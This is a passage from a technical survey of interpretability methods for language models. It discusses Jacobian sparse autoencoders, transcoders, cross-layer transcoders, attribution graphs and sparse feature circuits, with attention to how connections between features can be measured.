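The main experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with 32 active features per SAE and 300 million training tokens. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, Farnik and colleagues measured the Jacobian on 10 million tokens. The share of entries above each threshold they tried was much smaller with the penalty than with ordinary SAEs.

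The Jacobian's sparsity depended on λ. At small values, the pair behaved like two ordinary SAEs. Above 1, all the quality measures got worse. In between, some values made the Jacobian far sparser while only slightly worsening the model's predictions when reconstructions replaced the original activations. The best value was about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and about 1 for Pythia-70m. When every layer used the same settings, middle layers generally did worse than early and late ones, so tuning each layer separately may work better.

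The Jacobian penalty left features about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and a model then predicted from the description whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. Jacobian SAEs and ordinary SAEs had very similar scores.

The connections were harder to interpret than the features. Farnik and colleagues had expected the derivative between two features to correlate with the features' activations. In Pythia-70m, the correlations over a sample of 10,000 tokens were mostly around 0.1, so researchers cannot find strong connections by looking for strongly active features.

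Farnik and colleagues also report how large the derivatives are. For each pair of features that is ever active together, they average the absolute derivative over the tokens where it is nonzero:

| Model and layer | Median pair | Average pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0087 | 0.0133 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0045 | 0.0072 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

The median entry is just below the usual threshold of 0.01 in the smallest model and about one-fifteenth of it in the largest, so counts of entries above 0.01 cannot be compared between models.

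For weak coupling, the total of the small entries matters more than their number. If 31 of a downstream feature's 32 inputs had the median size, they would add up to 0.27 in Pythia-70m and 0.02 in Pythia-410m. The strongest connections in Pythia-410m have derivatives of about 0.4, so a total of 0.02 would be small next to one of them. This is a rough estimate, because the median gives rare pairs the same weight as common ones, which make up more of the pairs on a typical token.

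### Lowering the penalty by shrinking features

Farnik and colleagues fix the lengths of the decoder's columns so that training cannot lower the penalty just by rescaling the upstream features. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* gives the same reason for fixing these lengths in ordinary SAEs with a penalty on activations.

Downstream features are less protected against shrinking derivatives, because the Jacobian contains their encoder rows, whose lengths are unconstrained. If training multiplies a downstream feature's encoder row and bias by a factor *c* below 1, all the derivatives in its row of the Jacobian are also multiplied by *c*. Its decoder column cannot grow to compensate, so the feature's contribution to the reconstruction shrinks too. Only the reconstruction error penalizes this shrinkage.

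A simple model shows how the two forces balance. Let E be the error that would result from removing the feature altogether, and P the sum of its absolute derivatives at full size, both averaged over tokens. If the feature's errors do not interact with those of others, the part of the loss that depends on *c* is

(1 − *c*)²E + λ*c*P/*k*²,

and it is smallest at

*c* = 1 − λP/(2*k*²E).

So every downstream feature shrinks somewhat. Features that matter little for reconstruction, or that have many connections, shrink the most. TopK strengthens this effect because a feature with smaller activations is less likely to be among the 32 it keeps.

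This could explain why quality declines almost entirely in the output SAE as λ grows, a question Farnik and colleagues leave to future work. The penalty can change only the direction of the input SAE's decoder columns, but it can change both the direction and the length of the output SAE's encoder rows. Comparing the average size of *ŷ* with that of *y* at different values of λ would test this explanation.

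Farnik and colleagues check for uniform shrinkage by comparing several norms of the Jacobian. On layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the norms that depend mostly on the few largest entries stayed roughly constant while the L1 and L2 norms fell. They conclude that the Jacobian becomes slightly smaller but mostly sparser.

This rules out uniform shrinkage, but the simple model predicts uneven shrinkage. If features with many weak connections shrink while those with a few strong ones keep their size, the norms change in the way Farnik and colleagues observed. Dividing each derivative by the typical size of its downstream feature, as proposed above, would remove this ambiguity because the shrinking factor cancels.

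In a post about the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik acknowledges that shrinkage distorts the threshold count and leaves the choice of a better measure mostly to future work. He also reports that the team tried about a dozen penalties and that one, SCAD, seemed slightly better than the L1 norm. SCAD grows like the L1 norm for small entries but levels off for large ones, so it shrinks strong connections less. The paper uses the L1 norm for simplicity.

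### The control with random weights

Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on copies of the models with random weights, because a method that finds sparse connections in any network would reveal little about what networks learn. The Jacobians of the trained models were sparser with both ordinary SAEs and Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also produced a larger relative improvement in the trained models. In a plain-language summary, Farnik and colleagues take this to suggest that real models learn sparsity during training.

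The control is useful because a common alternative, scoring descriptions of SAE features, fails it. Heap and colleagues had found that these scores are about the same in random and trained transformers.

However, a reader of the post objected that training might merely make the MLP's output smaller, which would lower the threshold count without making the computation any sparser. The effect can be dramatic. Suppose the entries follow a bell curve around zero:

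| Standard deviation of the entries | Share above 0.01 in absolute value |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.005 | 4.6% |
| 0.0025 | 0.006% |

These four distributions have the same shape, so none is sparser than another.

The larger relative improvement in trained models is open to the same objection. Suppose the penalty halves every entry in both networks. If entries have a typical size of 0.02 in the random network and 0.01 in the trained one before the penalty, the count falls to half in the random network and to a seventh in the trained one. This difference comes entirely from the initial size of the entries. If training instead makes derivatives larger, the count understates how much sparser the trained model is.

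The reader proposed measures that ignore overall scale, such as the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. For 1,024 entries, this ratio is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, 32 if all have the same size, and about 25.5 if they follow a bell curve centered on zero, whatever its width. Farnik agreed with much of the criticism but preferred to normalize by norms that depend on the largest entries, and did not consider the comparison with random networks a central claim.

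Another difficulty is that randomizing all of the model's weights changes the MLP's inputs as well as the MLP. A trained model may have sparser Jacobians because its earlier layers produce cleaner features, even if the MLP has not learned a sparse computation. A tighter control would randomize a single MLP, preserving the overall scale of its derivatives, and leave the rest of the model as trained.

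### What the method leaves out

Jacobian SAEs cover a single MLP, so they cannot show a circuit that spans several layers. They also do not yet handle gated MLPs, which compute

*y* = W₂(φ(*g*) ⊙ *u*), with *g* = W_g*x* and *u* = W_u*x*,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists neuron by neuron. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy, and the formula bears this out. By the product rule, the Jacobian becomes

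J = W_enc · W₂ · [diag(φ′(*g*) ⊙ *u*) · W_g + diag(φ(*g*)) · W_u] · W_dec,

which needs only one more large matrix multiplication than before.

These Jacobians may or may not be sparse. Another reader of *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* pointed to evidence that transcoders, substitute layers trained to imitate an MLP, work less well on gated models, and suspected that Jacobian SAEs might too. Unlike the slopes in an ungated ReLU network, both diagonal matrices usually vary with the input even when no neuron switches on or off, so a connection that is weak at one input has more ways to become strong at another.

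The post also makes an argument close to Simon's. Farnik writes that to understand a system, we must be able to break it into small chunks that each depend on few others. If each chunk depends on 100,000 others, understanding is probably impossible. Farnik labels this as speculation and concludes that interpretability is almost certainly doomed if no sparse description exists.

Simon's theory also allows many connections between groups, as long as their total influence is weak. For example, 100,000 influences of 10⁻⁷ each add up to only 0.01. An argument from decomposability therefore supports looking for weak total influence between groups at least as much as looking for few connections.

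### Predicting the next layer's features

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (November 2026), Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin train each layer's features to predict the next layer's features, and do not penalize derivatives.

At each layer, an encoder turns the residual stream into a few active features *z*. A decoder uses these to predict the stream after the layer, rather than reconstructing the encoder's input. The next layer's encoder converts this prediction into predicted features *ẑ*′, and the loss is the squared difference between *ẑ*′ and *z*′, the features of the true next state. Training runs from the last layer to the first, so each layer has a fixed target. The last layer instead learns to match the model's output distribution. In a preliminary stage, every layer before the last predicts the ordinary stream vector with 64 active features. The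 main stage allows only 32.

Apart from TopK, every step from *z* to *ẑ*′ is linear. The predictor's Jacobian is therefore

M = W_enc′ · W_dec,

restricted to the features that TopK selects on each side. Here W_enc′ is the next layer's encoder. In the formula for Jacobian SAEs, the MLP's weights and slopes stand between these two matrices. Their absence makes the connections independent of the input, except for which features are active. The prediction also covers the whole layer, including the skip connection. But M describes the predictor and not the model, and since the predictor sees only one token's vector, it has no access to what attention brings in from earlier tokens.

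To measure how concentrated these connections are, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin calculate the share of each upstream feature's total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 Large, this share averages 55% with the new method, compared with 37% for the best of seven other methods and 23% for an ordinary SAE. The new method also ranked first in the other seven models they tested.

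These shares are surprisingly high. With 20,480 features in 1,280 dimensions, random directions of equal length would put only about 0.1% of the weight on the top five targets, because the many tiny overlaps with other features would make up most of the total. The difference may come from alignment between features or from unequal scales. The measure cancels the scale of the upstream feature but not that of the downstream ones, so a few downstream features with very long encoder rows would be among the strongest targets of almost every upstream feature. Reporting how many different features appear among the top targets would help distinguish these explanations.

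In the first of two controls, another copy received the same amount of training but kept the ordinary stream vector as its target. Its top-five share was only 31%, so the increase in concentration comes from predicting sparse features and not from additional training.

The second control bears directly on the value of a sparse connection matrix. Instead of passing the prediction through the residual stream, they let training fit a free matrix from one layer's features to the next's:

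| Method (average of eight models) | Weight on the five strongest targets | How well one layer's feature scores predict the next's (R²) | Distortion of the model's output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the layer changes nothing | – | 0.32 | 0.208 |
| Free matrix | 77% | 0.31 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 54% | 0.59 | 0.048 |

The free matrix has by far the most concentrated connections, yet its features predict the next layer no better than assuming that the layer does nothing. A learned connection matrix can therefore be very sparse without capturing what the layer computes. Jacobian SAEs are less prone to this failure because their Jacobian includes the MLP's actual weights, which SAE training cannot change. Training can still change the features between which the Jacobian is measured.

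Researchers can also use the predictor's connections to follow a feature through several layers. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", has a recognizable successor in each of the next three layers. A feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it. A language model compared descriptions of 50 features with those of their strongest targets and rated 72% of the pairs as expressing the same concept, versus 2% of random pairs.

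Even so, most of the weight leaves such a chain. The strongest targets in the positive-evaluation chain receive 31%, 29% and 27% of the weight at the three steps, which multiply to 2.4% of the feature's total over three layers. Following one successor at a time doesn't show whether the other 97.6% stays within a small set of related features, as it would in a weakly coupled group, or spreads across the whole dictionary.

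## Replacing a layer with a transcoder to make connections readable

In a Jacobian SAE, the MLP's neurons stand between the two sets of features, so a connection can change whenever a neuron switches on or off. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP with a wider one whose hidden neurons are themselves the features. Each connection between features in different layers then includes a factor that is the same for every input, and researchers can compute that factor from the weights alone. However, these connections describe the transcoder, which may not work the way the original MLP does.

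### One dictionary in place of the MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to study transcoders in detail. Given the MLP's input *x*, a transcoder computes

*z* = ReLU(W_enc *x* + b_enc) and TC(*x*) = W_dec *z* + b_dec,

and training minimizes

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

A transcoder has the same formulas as an SAE, but its output has to match the MLP's output for the same input, rather than the input itself.

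A pair of Jacobian SAEs keeps the original MLP, puts a dictionary on each side of it and makes the map between the two dictionaries sparse. A transcoder replaces the MLP with an imitation that has a single dictionary in the middle. Its sparsity penalty acts only on the activations, so nothing in its loss makes the connections few or weak.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that describe the model as a whole. An experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some feature after the MLP. On other inputs, English surnames might activate the same feature, and the Polish feature might sometimes have no effect. A derivative at one input can't rule out either possibility.

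### The connection between two features

Take feature *i* of one layer's transcoder and feature *j* of a later layer's. Let *d*ᵢ be the decoder vector of *i*, which is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and *e*ⱼ the encoder vector of *j*, which is the direction it responds to. The contribution of *i* to *j* follows in three steps:

1. Feature *j* has the activation ReLU(*e*ⱼ · *x* + *b*ⱼ), where *x* is the stream vector at its layer. If *j* is active, the ReLU changes nothing.
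2. The stream is the sum of everything that earlier parts added, so *e*ⱼ · *x* splits into one dot product for each part.
3. The earlier MLP added approximately its transcoder's output, which is the sum of *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all its features, plus a constant.

Feature *i* therefore contributes

*z*ᵢ · (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ).

The activation *z*ᵢ depends on the input. The dot product depends only on the trained weights.

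Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the upstream transcoder has three features, A, B and C. A downstream feature J has the encoder vector (1, 0.5, −0.5) and a bias of −2, and only the upstream transcoder adds to the stream.

| Upstream feature | Decoder vector | Dot product with J's encoder vector | First input: activation → contribution | Second input: activation → contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
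| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.1 | 3 → 3.3 | 0 → 0 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | 2 → −0.2 | 1 → −0.1 |
| C | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 1.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Total, including the bias | | | 1.1, so J is on | −0.6, so J is off |

The dot product is also an entry of a Jacobian. If *z*ᵢ rises by a small amount, the stream moves by that amount along *d*ᵢ, and the value of *j* before its ReLU changes by *d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ times that amount. This covers only the direct path, since paths through the MLPs in between count as connections to and from other features.

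The relation is linear only if attention and normalization stay fixed. An attention head multiplies the stream vector of one token by a constant matrix W_OV and by a score *s*, which measures how strongly another token attends to it. With *s* fixed, feature *i* contributes *z*ᵢ · *s* · (*e*ⱼ · W_OV*d*ᵢ) to feature *j* at the other token. If *s* were not fixed, it would depend on the features at both tokens.

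Normalization usually divides the stream vector by its root mean square, *r*, before the MLP. With *r* fixed, the derivative is (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)/*r*. If *r* responds to the change, the derivative becomes

[*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ − (*x* · *d*ᵢ)(*x* · *e*ⱼ)/‖*x*‖²] / *r*.

At the first input of the example, *x* is (2.4, 3.0, 1.6). The expression in brackets is 0.43 for A, compared with a dot product of 1.1, and −0.65 for B, compared with −0.1. The effect is this large because A and B make up the whole stream. It should be much smaller in a real model, where each feature is a small part of the stream. But it can link any feature to any other, so holding *r* fixed leaves out small, widespread influences that a degree of coupling has to add up.

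### The 2024 experiments

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters, and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion. They put each transcoder in place of its MLP and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At equal sparsity, transcoders did as well as or better than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, they tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

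They also examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which kind each was. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference that could easily be chance. Of these, 16 SAE features but only 6 transcoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) later found a clearer advantage for transcoders. It also improved on them with "skip transcoders", which add a linear path from input to output. That path makes connections harder to follow, because influence can cross the layer without passing through any feature.

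Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by every token's embedding uses only fixed weights and shows which tokens drive the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". In blind case studies, the team tried to identify features from their connections and activations without reading the text. One feature's connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. The team guessed that it marked semicolons between citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this.

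The main case study was the "greater-than" circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small predicts a number above 37. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to neurons in the MLP of layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues ran all 100 versions of the prompt and picked out the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. These features' strongest fixed connections through one attention head in layer 9 were to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

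A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance on the task, and it took many more neurons to match them. The 24th feature raised the probability of all years equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP's performance.

### From transcoders to attribution graphs

Consecutive layers often amplify the same feature, so a separate transcoder for each layer produces long chains of near-copies. Ameisen and colleagues shorten these chains with their cross-layer transcoder, whose features can add to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. If *a*ᵏ is the vector of feature activations at layer *k*, the reconstructed output of layer *l*'s MLP is

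*ŷ*ₗ = Σ W_dec^(k→l) *a*ᵏ, summed over all *k* ≤ *l*.

On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer version contained a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged those features into features at the first layer.

Replacing every MLP at once is a demanding test of transcoders. When a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because they were ones where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

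To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute so that it matches the original exactly, and then build the graph:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalization factors, which stay fixed from then on.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction.
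3. They draw a node for each active feature, token embedding and error term, and for the most likely output tokens.
4. For each edge, they multiply the source's activation by the summed weights of all direct paths, including those through attention heads.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The exact match in step 2 holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the substitute works like the model. The error terms are also constants, so they stay fixed when something upstream changes, even though the real MLP's output would change. This is one reason to test the graphs by intervention.

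Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. They call the resulting matrix A. The sum

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

then gives each node's influence on every other along paths of any length. On one prompt, a strict threshold kept 55 nodes where a loose one kept 236. The share of influence that the remaining nodes explained fell from 87% to 70%.

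For any node with inputs, the entries in its row of A add up to 1, as in Courtois's transition matrices, but here the steps run backwards from the output to the prompt. The division also cancels the units of both features. If someone sorted the nodes into groups, the sum of a node's row entries outside its own group would be a degree of coupling comparable across features. This measure would apply only to a single prompt, and it would count influences that cancel each other as if they added up.

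### Interference

Unlike a graph for one prompt, the fixed weights form a single matrix for all inputs, the starting point for Ando and Simon's theorems. But this matrix also contains interference, meaning large weights between features that are never active together. In the example, C's dot product with J is 1.0, almost as large as A's. If the two inputs are typical, C never lifts J above its threshold by itself and never occurs with A. J is then always off when C is on, so the weight between them has no effect on typical inputs.

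In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest fixed connections of a feature that promotes names of games had no clear relation to games. Some such connections are unavoidable when many features share a space with far fewer dimensions. Among 10 million random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, about 16,000 have a dot product above 0.1 in absolute value with any given direction. A few dozen meaningful connections of that size would be hard to find among them. Training can prevent overlaps that cause errors, but it puts little pressure on overlaps between features that never occur together.

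Their correction for co-activation, described earlier, turns the fixed weight *V*ᵢⱼ from feature *i* to feature *j* into

*V*ᵢⱼ · E[*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ] / E[*a*ⱼ],

where E is the average over tokens. If the two inputs in the example are equally common, the corrected weights are 3.3 for A, −0.2 for B and 0 for C. These are the contributions at the only input where J is active.

Alternatively, one can look only at features that are active in a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues did this for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of the fixed connections made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for sums ending in 5. The model needs such intermediate features because each feature adds up its inputs linearly before applying its threshold. A feature that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot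 detect a sum of 5 in one step.

Interference makes it hard to read the degree of coupling from the weights. Adding up all the weights that enter a group greatly overstates the coupling. For 10 million random features, the absolute dot products with one encoder vector add up to about 250,000, but the hundred or so features active on a given token contribute only about 2.5 of that.

The corrected weights have the opposite problem. C's corrected weight is zero only because A and C never occur together. If A and B take their values from the first input and C takes its value from the second, J rises from 1.1 to 2.6. The criterion for weak coupling proposed earlier covers such mixtures, because it requires someone who ignores C's group to be right whatever that group does. A better estimate would sum the weights over the most harmful set of features that could plausibly be active at once, which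 requires knowing which sets are plausible.

### Reconstruction in 2026

Cross-layer transcoders usually control sparsity with a penalty, which makes the final number of active features hard to predict. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, fix the number for the whole model instead. For each token, they rank the features of all layers together by activation times decoder length, and keep the top 360. They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers:

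| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| TopK, 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Completeness is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. Even with the best method, error terms supply about 10% of a typical node's input, and over several steps this adds up to 38% of the influence on the output. Error terms belong to no group, so such a graph could not be used to establish that coupling between groups is 1%.

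More features help only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance falls in proportion to the number of features to the power −0.16. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. Size is already a problem, because every layer needs a separate decoder for each later layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the number of weights as

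*ed*²(*L*² + 3*L*)/2

for *L* layers, a stream of *d* dimensions and *ed* features per layer. For the transcoders in the table, this comes to about 94 billion weights, to explain a model with 8 billion.

Smaller models are easier to approximate with transcoders. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

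Barez and colleagues write that middle layers are often reconstructed more accurately than others, but Zhuo and colleagues measured the reverse. With ten features in every layer, the unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15 to 19, about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, and below 4% in the last.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, also found the middle layers hardest. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image half splits a picture into patches and adds one summary token, which determines the classification. On CIFAR-100, they replaced the MLPs of all 12 layers in one version of the model:

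| What they replaced | Accuracy with cross-layer transcoders | Accuracy with per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| All layers, summary token only | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 62.1% | 61.1% |
| All layers, all tokens | 51.1% | 53.9% |

The second row is a weak test because the original MLPs still process every patch and attention passes the results to the summary token. In the last row, accuracy falls by more than ten points with cross-layer transcoders, even though they explain about 91% of each layer's variance on average. Small errors add up across layers, as weak coupling does.

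### A substitute that skips a step

A substitute can also reproduce every output perfectly and still have the wrong connections. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) shows this with a two-layer network built by hand. The network takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1, and tests whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons, such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1). The second layer has one neuron, which adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and fires only if both pairs differ.

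With enough pressure toward sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The real network's answer depends entirely on the comparisons, and cutting the link between the layers breaks it, but in the transcoder the comparisons have no connection to the answer. Measuring coupling in the transcoder would therefore give zero for the network's most important connection. Per-layer transcoders kept the intermediate step.

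The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to four layers with equal strength has only twice the length of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features have four times the length in total. Cross-Layer TopK replaces this penalty with a limit on the number of active features, so a feature can write to more layers without counting more toward the limit.

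The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The pattern is milder in Qwen3-8B-Base, where Cross-Layer TopK activates the most features in layer 16 and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each decoder vector separately. A reader who tried a version of this penalty on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

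The two kinds of transcoder can also yield different explanations of the same behaviour. When Gemma-2-2B reproduces the MIT software license, it predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders show general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features specific to "sell". Suppressing the verb features changes the prediction to "selling", and in an invented license it similarly shifts predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph looks like pure memorization.

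In the per-layer graph, memorizing the license shares features with ordinary grammar, while in the cross-layer graph the two look separate. The steering result favours the per-layer account, but Lange and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out the cross-layer one without knowing the true circuit. Anyone who finds weakly coupled groups with one kind of transcoder should therefore check whether they also appear with the other.

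## Measuring connections by removing them

A transcoder replaces part of the model, so its connections may not be the model's own. A more direct test is to keep the model's weights, remove a feature or an edge, and measure how much the output changes. Sparse feature circuits do this for features, and a benchmark called SCALAR does it for edges. The results can differ from a Jacobian's, since a model may work without an edge that has a large derivative but rely on many edges that have small ones.

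### The effect of one feature on one output

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, explain one behaviour at a time. To study how a model matches verbs to subjects, they use pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number *m* that measures the model's preference between two verbs, such as log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a feature is the change in *m* when the model reads the first input but the feature takes the activation *a*′ that it has on the second, instead of its own activation *a*:

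IE = *m*(first input, with *a* replaced by *a*′) − *m*(first input).

Suppose *m* is −3 on "The teacher", so the model clearly prefers "is". If replacing a plural-noun feature's activation with its value on "The teachers" raises *m* to −1, the feature's indirect effect is 2. All later parts of the model respond to the change, so the effect includes every path from the feature to the output. When there is no natural second input, Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero instead.

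Measuring every effect exactly would take a separate run of the model for each feature. The cheapest shortcut, attribution patching, multiplies a derivative by the change in activation:

IE ≈ (∂*m*/∂*a*) · (*a*′ − *a*).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all features at once. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over several points between *a* and *a*′ (ten here) before multiplying.

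The difference matters when a threshold lies between the two activations. Let *m* = ReLU(*a* − 1), with *a* = 0 and *a*′ = 3, so the true effect is 2. The derivative at 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients takes the derivative at ten points, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3. The derivative is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the others, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. As the number of points increases, the estimate for a single feature approaches the true effect, because the integral of the derivative is the total change. Marks and colleagues chose integrated gradients, although it is slower, because a single derivative underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

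SAEs also miss part of every activation vector. In the first version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that this part made up 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70m. They add it back as error terms and treat these as nodes alongside the features, as in attribution graphs.

### From features to edges

An edge gets a similar score. For an edge from an upstream feature *u* to a downstream feature *d*, Marks and colleagues use the estimate

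score = (∂*m*/∂*d*) · (∂*d*/∂*u*) · (*u*′ − *u*).

The first factor is how much the output depends on the downstream feature, the middle factor is an entry of the Jacobian, and the last is how much the upstream feature differs between the two inputs. If *m* changes by 0.3 per unit of the downstream feature, the Jacobian entry is 0.5, and the upstream feature changes by 4, the edge's score is 0.6. With the same Jacobian entry, the score is zero if the upstream feature is equally active in both inputs or if the output doesn't depend on the downstream feature.

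The units of both features cancel, so the score, unlike a raw derivative, does not depend on how the features are scaled. However, it measures the edge's role in only one task, and an edge that matters a great deal in other tasks can score zero.

The residual stream before a layer affects the stream after it directly, and also through the layer's attention and MLP parts, which have features of their own. To avoid counting these indirect routes twice when measuring edges between the two streams, Marks and colleagues subtract from ∂*d*/∂*u* the product of the derivatives along each indirect route.

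They then average the scores over many examples. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose average scores exceed a threshold in absolute value, with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Averaging can hide an edge that the model uses on every example. If it scores +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, its average is zero.

The researchers set the thresholds by hand. Some of their circuits use 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges. The circuit for continuing numbered lists uses 0.4 and 0.04, and one for predicting "to" before a verb uses 0.25 and 0.001.

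### Small circuits for subject and verb

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". To measure a circuit C, they hold every node outside it at its average activation over the task's sentences, and compute

faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(M) − *m*(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone accounts for the whole preference. Completeness, which here has a different meaning from the transcoder score of that name, is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. Its ideal value is 0.

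About 100 nodes accounted for most of the preference in Pythia-70m, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. The 100 nodes in Pythia-70m are about 1% of the features active in a six-token sentence. The averages that Marks and colleagues report for all the model's SAEs add up to about 1,860 active features per token, or some 11,000 for six tokens. Removing only a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb.

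The scores leave out the first third of the network because early features respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. The scores also depend on the error nodes. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance collapsed, while removing those of the MLP and attention parts reduced it less.

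The circuits that people can read are less faithful. For sentences with a relative clause, the researchers raised the threshold until they could label every node. This left 86 nodes in Pythia-70m and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, and each circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Both circuits contain a direct route, in which features that detect a singular or plural subject promote matching verbs. They also contain a second route, in which features that detect the end of the clause help carry the subject's grammatical number to that point.

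Marks and colleagues found that neurons did much worse, with about 1,500 needed to explain half the preference in Pythia-70m and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. But they counted coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, rather than the values after the nonlinear function. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B using those values, and the circuits were about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. When they also used a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, so small circuits are not unique to SAE features.

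### Few nodes and many edges

The faithfulness test removes nodes but keeps every connection between the remaining nodes, including those below the edge threshold, so it does not show that the edges drawn in the circuit are sufficient.

Arora and colleagues did remove edges, keeping only the strongest of up to 500,000 possible edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. With the best of three ways of scoring edges, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, although it is 20% of 500,000. If all 1,000 neurons remain, each has about 100 incoming edges on average.

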